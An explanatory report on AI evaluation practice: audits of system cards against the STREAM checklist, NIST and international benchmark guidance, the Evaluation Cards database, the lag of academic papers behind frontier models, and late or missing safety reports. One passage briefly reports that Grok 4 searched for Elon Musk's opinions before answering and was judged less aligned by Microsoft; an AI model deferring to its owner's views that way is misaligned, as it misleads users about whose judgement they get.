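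Counting criteria met "at least partly" is generous. If OpenAI's best test had met each of the 11 criteria only partly, it would have earned 5.5 points out of 20. These counts are also for the best tests. Another OpenAI test, a set of long-form questions on biological risk, met 8 of 22 criteria.

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues also took the best grade earned by any test in any of the cards. On this combined measure, the three companies at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and fully met eight of those. A developer could therefore improve a good deal just by copying its rivals' reporting. For instance, all three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave confidence intervals for it but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human score but no confidence intervals. A reader needs both to tell whether a model's lead over the experts is more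 than noise.

The missing human scores mattered most for Gemini. Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, a practice that can lead to ratcheting, and its chart showed a modest improvement on each of six tests. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Readers who saw only Google's chart could not have known that the model was near expert level.

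None of the three companies even partly met any of the remaining seven criteria. None showed a sample question with an answer, described its elicitation in full or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and described them as covering "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have shown which, and would hardly have contaminated later models.

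The audit's three authors had all helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. The companies had published their cards before STREAM existed, so nobody had asked them for these details in this form. But Reed and colleagues picked some of the most detailed cards of the time, and some other developers had published too little to grade, so the audit probably makes the industry of spring 2025 look better than it was. It can't establish how developers report now, and Reed and colleagues asked for repeat studies because they expected it to date quickly.

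### From scores to safety

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) that models often performed strongly on the tests, yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why the results showed that a model was safe. More detail on how a test was run would not fix this, because a reader could know every setting and still not understand why a model that rivals experts on biology questions cannot help a novice build a weapon.

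The companies may well have had good reasons. Answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory, so a model could beat experts on a quiz and still be of little practical help. But if so, the quiz is nearly useless as evidence of safety once models do well on it, and a developer that makes this argument should say what other evidence it has.

The audit found that companies had done part of this work. OpenAI had internal "indicative thresholds" for deciding that a model might have reached a dangerous level, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Neither stated concretely what combination of results would change its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which an imaginary developer tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise the risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model improving novices'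 performance by 30 percentage points or more, and attackers getting past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.

Reed and colleagues accept that fixed rules are premature when nobody knows how much weight each test deserves. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would have raised concern, which the developer could revise later with an explanation. That seems a modest request, since a safety team that cannot name any result that would have worried it has not really used the tests to reach its conclusion.

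### Standards for other tests and testers

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance for developers, customers and third-party evaluators that applies to every subject. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, warns against generalising a result beyond what the benchmark measures, and treats whether to allow internet access during a test as an especially consequential choice.

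STREAM calls for one sample question and answer. NIST's draft goes further by suggesting that evaluators consider publishing results for each item, and it describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had put 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs, gives a good reason to release transcripts. The researchers had an AI model check full transcripts from tau-bench, the customer service test, against a fixed set of rules. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation among all the models, which the final scores could not have shown.

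The Princeton researchers also wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, but repeated runs also show whether a model behaves consistently. The researchers found that, among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. A developer that announces higher accuracy therefore tells customers little about whether the model will do the same job correctly each time.

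In July 2026, other governments' institutes were still citing the January draft of AI 800-2. NIST has since moved on to another type of test, and on 24 November it opened a draft on uplift for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help that a system gives its users, and STREAM covers it only in an appendix. "SI" presumably stands for superintelligence, since the responsible NIST centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

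The institutes that cited the draft belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which covers nine countries and the European Union. They wrote the network's *Best Practice* (2026) for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It adds advice on elicitation and record-keeping. Evaluators should keep full logs of what the model and any AI grader did, and record each change to the prompts or settings, the reason for it and its effect. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform worse on one service than on another.

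The most valuable advice concerns tuning, because testers who try many prompts and report only the best result will overstate the model's ability. The best result is partly luck. If testers try ten equally good prompts on a 100-question test, and the model's true score is 80% with each, the standard error of one result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If the ten results varied independently, the best would be about 6 points too high on average. With the same 100 questions each time, the results would vary less, so the bias would be smaller but still upward.

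The network therefore recommends splitting the questions. Testers would explore with two to five of them, tune their prompts on 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This removes the bias but makes the score less precise. With 25 questions left, the standard error in the example doubles to 8 points, and the 95% interval extends about 16 points either way. Testers therefore cannot tune heavily on a small benchmark and also get a precise score from it. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A report should at least disclose whether the testers tuned on the questions they scored.

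The network's advice does not cover safeguard tests, the interpretation of results, or most issues specific to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks. So it helps least with the question Stein-Perlman raised.

In November 2025, Ruchira Dhar and colleagues proposed EvalCards, standard disclosure sheets for researchers and practitioners who report on language models. As with STREAM, somebody has to fill them in, and developers have often ignored such forms. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) took this as a reason to build a system that fills in the forms automatically. Their project, *Evaluation Cards*, is separate from EvalCards despite the similar name.

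### What a database of results shows

Anka Reuel led the project with colleagues from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff to decide what a report should contain. Then they combined existing databases into one public site, which covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results when it went online in June 2026.

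Most of the results come from Every Eval Ever, a common format and shared repository for evaluation results. By the time IBM Research published *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the repository had grown to about 230,000 results. Leshem Choshen, one of the project's leaders, expects that "the discrepancies will come to light" once all the results are in one place.

Evaluation Cards traces each score to its exact source. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" refers to the accuracy that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured on MATH-500, one of several tests with similar names. The site gives no grades, but for every score it shows who reported it, whether the basic settings are available, how complete the documentation is, and whether other reports of the same score disagree.

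Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of entries, each a combination of one model, benchmark and metric, lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, they checked only for the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For tests of agents, they also checked for the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run, and no entry had the last two.

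Developers reported their evaluation settings less fully than outsiders did. The database had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%.

A reader should doubt a figure of exactly zero, because the database takes its results from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. A developer that explains its settings in a footnote or a PDF may therefore appear to have disclosed nothing. Some reasoning models do not let testers choose a temperature, so that field is empty for a good reason. The 96.5% also describes leaderboards and testing firms more than developers, who seem to be the only source for just 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks and less for other types. In many cases the software may have missed a detail that the EvalEval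 Coalition counts as undisclosed and treats as "a claim deliberately not made".

Similar caution applies to the finding that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the recommended documentation (three of 28 fields). Reuel and colleagues had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the other two thirds, most fields were probably empty because the database had no description, even where the benchmark's own paper contained the information.

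The finding on repeated measurement is more reliable. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps will be due to chance, since the threshold is the same however many questions a test has. But if about half of the scores that were checked differ noticeably, readers have reason to doubt the far larger number that nobody has checked. Independent results are also scarcer for agents than for safety benchmarks. Developers are the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmark results. The scarcity for agents is a problem because a score on an agent test depends heavily on the harness.

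Even if the percentages overstate what developers hide, they measure what a reader can find without opening hundreds of documents, which may be what matters to someone comparing ten models.

### The choice of what to show

STREAM and similar checklists apply to the tests that a developer chose to report. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and one of them compares the two on 20 benchmarks. Its model will win on about ten by luck. If the company's launch post shows only those ten, readers will see its model win every comparison, yet each result could still earn full marks for reporting.

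Nobody outside a company knows how often this happens, but developers have ample opportunity to do it. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in launch announcements from 2025, most of which only one developer used. Developers' choices can differ for innocent reasons. A developer may have built a test for a new product, or dropped an old one on which every model now scores close to 100%. McCaslin and colleagues mention worse cases from earlier research, in which companies tried several variants of a model on a benchmark or compared their model with a competitor's outdated scores.

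A checklist can make selective reporting slightly worse. OpenAI's card for o3 would have looked better in the audit if it had left out the test that met only 8 of 22 criteria, but readers would have lost a result. Registering a list of tests in advance would solve most of this problem, because readers could see which tests were missing. The international network describes such preregistration as best practice. The Evaluation Cards site has a field for it, but the field was empty for every benchmark.

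In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power, testing and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two years are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition had new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Training data and computing power, which have little to do with testing, were among the weakest areas. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that the reporting of evaluations got worse. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions if it wants to.

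### Whether longer system cards help

A defender of the developers could reply that all this evidence is out of date. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long and very likely contains much that the 2025 cards lacked. Reed and colleagues themselves had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

But the audit showed that a longer card does not necessarily give more detail about each test. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had about 120 pages, roughly four times as many as OpenAI's card for o3. The best-reported test in each card met the same number of criteria, although fewer criteria applied to OpenAI's. The extra pages mostly covered other subjects, such as the model's behaviour and welfare.

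Some of the 2026 cards still have gaps. Reuel and Hardy could not find the number of questions in OpenAI's hallucination test anywhere in the long document released with GPT-6 Astra. STREAM applies only to chemical and biological tests, so OpenAI did not violate it here. Still, the number of questions is the easiest detail on the list to supply, and a document that long had room for it.

Anthropic's chapter on general capabilities covers some fifty tests in 56 pages, or about a page each. Full reporting would not take much more space. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria, and a developer can describe a shared setup once for all its tests. At two pages per test, the chapter would grow to about 100 pages. The writing would take time in the busy weeks before a release, but the testers already have most of the facts, which they need to run the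 tests.

Extra pages also make a report harder to use. The policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time to piece together technical details, and a missing setting is hard to notice in 319 pages of prose. Developers could keep their long documents and add a table with the same fields for every test. A missing setting would then show up as an empty cell, and databases such as Every Eval Ever could copy the settings along with the scores.

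## Why academic papers arrive too late

The models in an academic paper are often out of date by the time anyone can read it. Otherwise, papers ought to fill many of the gaps that system cards leave, because reviewers can insist on missing details before publication.

In a randomised trial from Oxford University, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, members of the public asked AI models for health advice. The advice was often wrong, mostly because of how people asked, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, pointed out that the study covered only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, 21 months before the paper came out, and had since upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

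### From test to citation

Academic studies of AI models lose time at every stage. Researchers usually have to pick a model when they plan the study, so the model may be months old by the first test. Testing can take anywhere from hours for a benchmark to months for a trial with people. The researchers must then write the paper, and studies of academic publishing suggest a median wait from submission to publication of about 155 days for papers on coding, 189 in medicine and 231 in education.

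*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) estimates that a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication, while a model family lasts six to nine months before it is superseded. At those rates, between one and four successors appear before the trial is published.

The models tested in a paper keep ageing after publication, when other people start to cite it. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covered 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. The review appeared in March 2026, so even its newest studies were about six months old, and the models in them were older still. A health ministry that cites the review in 2027 will be relying on tests run in 2025 or earlier.

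This matters mainly because readers may not keep the tested model in mind. Someone who reads in February 2026 that AI gives bad health advice will probably think of the chatbot on their phone. The publication elicitation gap is the difference between the AI systems a paper tested and those its readers take it to describe.

### How far behind the papers are

A pre-registered audit of the academic literature, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, tried to measure part of this gap. The auditors searched the OpenAlex catalogue for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidate records. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the records and extracted the details, and two people coded a sample to check the model's work. The auditors included 18,574 papers that each tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical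 result.

The study compared the most capable model tested in each paper with the most capable model publicly available at the time of the test. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. A new generation of the same product has typically added about 12 points.

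The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier when the researchers tested it. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so that gap equals roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year on average, because the models researchers tested improved only about two thirds as fast as the frontier.

The growth was far from steady. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The dip is probably due to GPT-4, which was the most common model in papers from 2024 and stayed fairly close to the frontier for a long time. Researchers were also slow to stop using its successor, GPT-4o, which was still the most common model in papers from the first quarter of 2026, when it was almost two years old.

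Readers could correct for an old model if papers gave enough detail, but most don't. The auditors could search the full text of 4,757 papers for a test date, and 18.4% stated one. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. Among the full-text papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on.

Abstracts make the problem worse because many can lead readers to apply the results to systems that nobody tested. The auditors estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" in general rather than about the models in the study, and the odds of this rose by 23% a year. Coders can disagree about what counts as a general conclusion, and the estimate would be 50.2% with one coder's labels and 58.6% with the other's.

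### Three components of the gap

The audit divides the gap into three components: the use of an older model, the use of a weaker model from the same family as a better one, and settings that the paper does not report. A hypothetical example shows how they combine.

In March, a hospital team tests a cheap model with an ECI score of 115. The best model on the market that month scores 130, so the team's model is 15 points behind the frontier. Its developer had released a larger version, with a score of 121, on the same day as the smaller one. Six of the 15 points come from choosing the smaller version, and the other nine come from the age of the model family.

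The team also leaves reasoning off, and the model gets 60% of the diagnoses right. With reasoning on, it would have got 70%. The 15 points don't include this loss, because the ECI uses a model's best result on each benchmark across all the settings tried. If the paper doesn't mention the setting, readers can't tell that 60% is too low.

The paper comes out the following January, when the best model scores 140. The tested model is now 25 points behind, and the abstract reports that AI gets 60% of diagnoses right.

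In the real data, 4,014 papers had tested a model when a stronger sibling of about the same age was already available. The median difference between siblings was 12.63 points, but this figure depends on the release date used for GPT-4. Nearly two thirds of these papers had used GPT-3.5 Turbo when they could have used GPT-4. The audit counted two models as siblings if they were released at most 90 days apart, and its dates put these two exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, which excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54. The result also cannot show that researchers tend to choose weaker models, because the comparison included only papers where a stronger sibling existed.

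The evidence on unreported settings is stronger. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model, such as its tools, harness and prompting method. The share was still only 3.0% in 2026. Settings can change a score as much as a new model can, so a reader who knows only the model's name may badly misjudge what the test showed.

### How much depends on estimated dates

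To calculate how far a model was behind when researchers tested it, one has to know when they tested it. Most papers don't say, so the auditors assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
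| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main result) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

A longer assumed delay makes the gap smaller, because the model is then compared with an earlier frontier. The gap is positive and growing in every row, but the largest median is almost four times the smallest.

Among the 746 papers that stated a usable test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap to the frontier at the time of testing was only 3.52 points, or three to four months of progress. At least a quarter of them tested a model that was level with the frontier.

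Two things could explain the difference between 3.52 and 10.45. First, researchers who report their test date may also be more careful to use a current model. Papers that state a date do differ from the rest in some respects, since the odds of stating one were three to five times as high for papers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as for papers on models from smaller families. Second, the assumed delay of 180 days may be too short. It roughly matches the median wait from submission to publication, which leaves no time for analysing the results and writing the paper. Assuming a delay of a year gives a median of 3.83, close to the figure for the dated papers. The estimated dates could therefore account for nearly all of the difference, though the match doesn't prove that they do. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would show how much of the difference comes from the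 rule and how much from the kind of paper.

For readers, the first row of the table matters more than the third because it shows the gap on the day of publication, and publication dates are known. By this measure, the median paper was almost 15 points, or about 14 months, behind when it came out. The true gap is probably slightly larger, because the row still uses the test date for the few papers that state one. The gap on the test date matters mainly for judging whether researchers chose badly, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

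Even the first row depends on an assumption about ChatGPT. The auditors counted every paper that specified only "ChatGPT" as a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model. In 189 such papers the full text named the actual model, which was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 and equivalent in 70, so the assumption does exaggerate the gap. With a 180-day delay, the median falls from 10.45 to 9.01 points if the assumed version depends on the date, and to 7.49 if the auditors leave out every paper with an unspecified ChatGPT. It falls to 2.21 if every such paper used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, but that assumption is too generous. Among the 75 papers with tests run after the release of GPT-4o and an OpenAI model named in the full text, 46 used an older model.

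The audit also had quality-control problems. Its two human coders agreed on a paper's main model less often than the registered plan required, and the work continued even though the plan called for a halt. This probably matters less than the dates. The median is 10.45 if the auditors take the model closest to the frontier from each paper's list, and 14.01 if they take the one furthest behind.

So the direction of the result is well supported. It also holds on two other capability scales, one of them based on people's preferences between answers. The gap when researchers ran their tests could have been between about 3 and 10 points, so anyone quoting 10.45 should also state the assumption behind it.

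### Whether peer review is to blame

The first version of the audit attributed about a quarter of the lag to peer review. The September version drops that estimate and lists publication delay, limited budgets for using expensive models, and poor reporting of settings as possible causes, without estimating the share of each.

The table shows why such an estimate would be unreliable. Suppose we treat the drop from the first row to a later row as the part of the gap that arises after the test. With a 180-day delay, the drop is 14.84 − 10.45, or 4.39 points, which is 30% of the total. With 90 days it is 15%, and with a full year it is 74%. The result depends mostly on the assumed delay. It also doesn't separate writing time from review time.

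Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined 11,628 records on language models in healthcare from PubMed, an index of medical research. They measured the time from the release of the newest model each study named to the study's publication, a method that doesn't require knowing when the models were tested. The mean lag grew from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

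Some growth in the lag was inevitable, because a model that gets no more releases ages by one quarter every quarter. The lag would have grown by an estimated 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families. It actually grew by 0.329, so the move to newer models offset 1 − 0.329/0.753, or 56%, of the ageing. The literature audit also found that researchers moved to newer models more slowly than the frontier advanced. The two studies use different measures, but they are not fully independent evidence because they cover some of the same medical papers.

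The lag also depended on the type of study. The median randomised trial had tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint, which authors can post without waiting for review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the problem is researchers' choice of model rather than the time that research takes. They found that 62% of trials had tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that were still receiving releases, the lag was practically the same for trials and other designs.

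That conclusion doesn't follow, because slow publication can itself put a trial in the discontinued group. The study counts a family as discontinued if its last release came before 2024. A team that started a trial with ChatGPT in 2023 was using a current product, but if the paper took two years to appear, the trial counts as one of a discontinued family. Slowness is also hard to detect within the families still under development, because a paper that names GPT-4 is assigned the date of the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, whichever version the researchers used. The comparison included only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that it can't rule out an effect of timelines. Comparing each model's age when the trial began with its age at publication would settle the question.

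Like the audit, their method groups papers that mention only "ChatGPT" with those on GPT-3.5, and it uses only titles and abstracts. Only half of the trials specified a version in the title or abstract, so the 21-month figure may be too high.

### What papers still provide

A result from an old model is not necessarily wrong. The auditors treat a model's distance from the frontier as a separate question from whether the result is true, and leave it to future replications to test whether a given paper's main result would reverse on a current model. They also found that papers critical of AI did not, on average, use older models, contrary to a common suspicion that this explains their results. The difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant.

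Whether a finding lasts depends on what it is about. The next model will probably score higher on a medical exam, so the published score will be out of date. The Oxford trial's finding was about how people ask their questions, a problem that a better model might reduce but won't automatically fix. A launch post could hardly have produced this finding, since most of the tests in launch posts don't involve users.

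Controlled trials are academics' most valuable contribution, because they can show whether people do better with an AI system than without it. But they are rare. Chen and colleagues found only 19 randomised trials among their 4,609 studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues, whose broader search ran to June 2026, counted 84 among 11,628 records. On the fastest-growing subject, agents and teams of agents in medicine, they found 678 records but only seven prospective or controlled studies. Most of the literature is benchmark tests and reviews, which add less to what a good system card could provide.

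Independence is the other main advantage. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. This is an exaggeration, since outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute publish reports much faster than journals do. But they often depend on the developer for early access, while an academic who pays for an ordinary account can test a model and publish unfavorable results without anyone's permission.

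The case for peer review is weaker than one might expect. Reviewers can catch a bad comparison or an unsupported conclusion, but they evidently let many papers leave out when and how they tested the model. Ji Su Ko and colleagues checked 159 papers on medical uses of language models in leading journals and found that 96.9% stated the model version, but only 50.9% gave the date of the queries, 49.1% gave the exact prompts, and 6.3% stated whether the model had access to the web.

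These omissions make results harder to replicate. A developer can change or withdraw a model it hosts, so a later team needs the exact version and date even to know which model was tested. Replication is easier with open-weight models such as Llama 3, because a later team can run the same copy.

Peer review is therefore a poor channel for announcing what a new model can do, because people often have to make decisions about the model before the paper is published. It is better suited to questions whose answers should still hold after the model is replaced, such as whether doctors make fewer mistakes with AI advice, and to checking afterwards whether the launch claims were right.

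### Ways to make papers more useful

The simplest remedy is to post a preprint, with the test dates in it, as soon as the paper is written. This saves readers most of the five to eight months between submission and publication, but it does not shorten the study itself, and readers get an unreviewed version. The literature audit, for example, was available as a preprint within about five weeks of the last papers it covered. Its September version then lowered the median gap from 10.85 points to 10.45 and the gap's yearly growth from 5.53 to 4.07, and dropped a claim about peer review. Anyone who cited the earlier version for that claim now has to withdraw it. Early posting is still worthwhile if each version is dated and readers can see what changed.

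Re-running a study on new models would help more. For a benchmark, this takes little work if the researchers have kept their questions, prompts and scoring software in a form that others can use. They can then add a row to their results when a new model comes out, and the paper becomes a record of which weaknesses persist. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did something similar with their review by publishing the software that produces it, so anyone can update the figures.

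Trials are harder to repeat because they need new participants each time. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing them so that researchers can replace the model when a better one appears. Replacing it makes the estimate of each model's effect less precise. If 400 people take part and the model changes halfway, each model has 200 participants, and the margin of error for its effect is about 41% wider than if all 400 had used it. The researchers could pool the two halves, but the result would describe a mixture of models that nobody uses. The pooled result could still be useful, for example in showing whether giving doctors the best available model helps patients. The researchers would have to record which version each participant used.

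Early access would let academics start before a model's release. It could help with benchmark studies, but a few weeks' head start makes little difference to a trial that takes a year or more. It may also miss the main problem, since researchers often tested old or weak models when better ones were already on sale, plausibly because of cost. The auditors propose that funders pay for access to current models as part of research grants. That would probably help more academics than early access would, and the developer would have no say in who gets to test.

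For the reporting problem, the auditors propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its current version, 1.2, has 13 items:

| Subject | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Identification | Exact model version; provider and method of access; dates of the test |
| Context | Which sibling the researchers chose and why; whether the claim is about the frontier, systems in ordinary use or that sibling only; what they compared the model with |
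| Settings | Whether reasoning was on; how much effort the model could use; tools; harness; prompting method |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

Under the proposal, journals would reject a paper without review if it omitted the exact model version, the scope of the claim or, for models that have the option, whether reasoning was on. The auditors estimate that most papers could give this information in two sentences. Under the separate VERSIO-AI specification, the grounds for rejection are a missing version or test date, and the auditors have not yet reconciled the two rules.

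The list should include the test date and the scope of the claim. The test date is often the easiest item to supply, and its absence is the main reason the audit's own estimate is so uncertain. Stating the scope would stop authors from testing one cheap model and drawing conclusions about AI in general.

Medical research already has several reporting checklists, including CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials of AI that has asked for the model version since 2020. The auditors would prefer to add their items to guidelines like this one, which makes sense, as authors are more likely to fill in one form than two. The auditors plan to repeat the audit in 2028. Better reporting would let readers see in the methods section that the model was 21 months old, though it would not make the paper any newer. Journals could help people who read only the abstract by requiring it to name the model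 and the month of the test.

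## When developers publish, and when they should

Anyone who has to judge a model in its first weeks depends on what the developer has published by then, because academic papers come too late. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a product about three weeks before publishing its first system card, and xAI took about six weeks or more after a release to publish one. OpenAI also released another model with no card.

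A developer can publish at several moments, and its choice determines who can still use the information:

| Moment | Who can still act | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Method announced before the test | Anyone who later judges the result, because they can compare it with the plan | It can no longer change the setup or drop a bad result unnoticed |
| Report when staff start using the model | The company's board and staff, and governments | Rivals learn what is coming, and the model may still change |
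| Report before public release | Outside testers, companies that will resell the model, and makers of software it could attack | A delay, or results for a version that isn't final |
| Report on release day | Customers, journalists and governments, as they form a first judgement | Writing time in the busiest weeks |
| Report afterwards | Existing customers, and anyone who assesses the next model | Little except criticism |

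Outside testers who find a problem before release may still get the developer to fix it. Customers who read about the problem on release day can choose another model, but a month later many will have built this one into their products.

### Late and missing system cards

TIME reported most of the delays below, and Reed and colleagues give the date of Google's detailed report.

| Release | Date | Safety report | Delay | Developer's explanation |
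|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | System card | 22 days | It had tested the product rigorously |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, test details on 28 April, detailed report on 27 June | 22, 34 and 94 days | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | About 42 days or more | None |

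Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety results with it. On 2 April a spokesperson said that more safety information was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and that Google wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and publish a model card when the finished product came out. But by then, as TIME points out, anyone with a free account could already use the model, and Google had hundreds of millions of such users.

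An experimental label is a good reason to expect a revised card later, but it doesn't explain why there was no first card, because Doshi also said that Google had already run the safety tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to commit to a timetable for its reports (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Their definition is better than a label chosen by the developer, since anyone can check whether the public has access. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

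Meanwhile, outsiders had to guess what the delay meant. When the short card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought that Google might not have finished its tests, or might now be holding back results until the full launch (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) partly supports the second explanation, because in it Google promises one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability. Under that policy, a detailed report isn't late even if the public has already been using the model for three months. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release, so nothing the institute found could have affected the launch.

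OpenAI's deep research searches the web and writes long reports. If OpenAI had finished its tests by launch, as its explanation suggests, it already had the results and lacked only the document reporting them.

The case of GPT-4.1 is harder. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate card because the model was not at the frontier (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). It also argued that GPT-4.1 brought no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*). The reasoning seems to be that if a company's strongest model is safe enough to release, a weaker one probably is too.

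That argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI published the card for its stronger model, o3, two days after it launched GPT-4.1. Until then, the natural comparison was GPT-4o, and OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. The argument also doesn't cover a model's behaviour, since a weaker model can be easier to trick into giving harmful answers. OpenAI had described GPT-4.1's coding tests unusually carefully, even naming the 23 tasks it left out, so it evidently had time to document the tests that help sell a model.

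xAI gave no explanation for Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). When xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out, it described biology as the area of highest concern. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60% through the programming interface and 71% in the web app, against 22.1% for human experts. xAI did not state whether it used the easier single-answer format, so the lead may be smaller than it looks. Still, people assessing the model in July would have wanted to know about it.

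A late card also leaves doubt about what the developer originally released. xAI tested the versions available to customers when it wrote the card, and it credits much of their good behaviour to the system prompt, a set of instructions included in every conversation. It had already changed its prompts once after launch, because Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's opinions before answering. The card therefore can't show how well the safeguards worked in the first weeks. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its cloud service, ran its own safety tests and found it less aligned than other models it offered, but few customers could run such tests.

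All of these reports were voluntary in 2025, although laws have since set some deadlines.

### Reports on models released in 2026

xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was faster the next time. It launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 without a card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, and dated xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) 14 July. Software developers were the main early users, and the card lists xAI's consumer apps as still to come, so people who use Grok only in those apps could read the report first.

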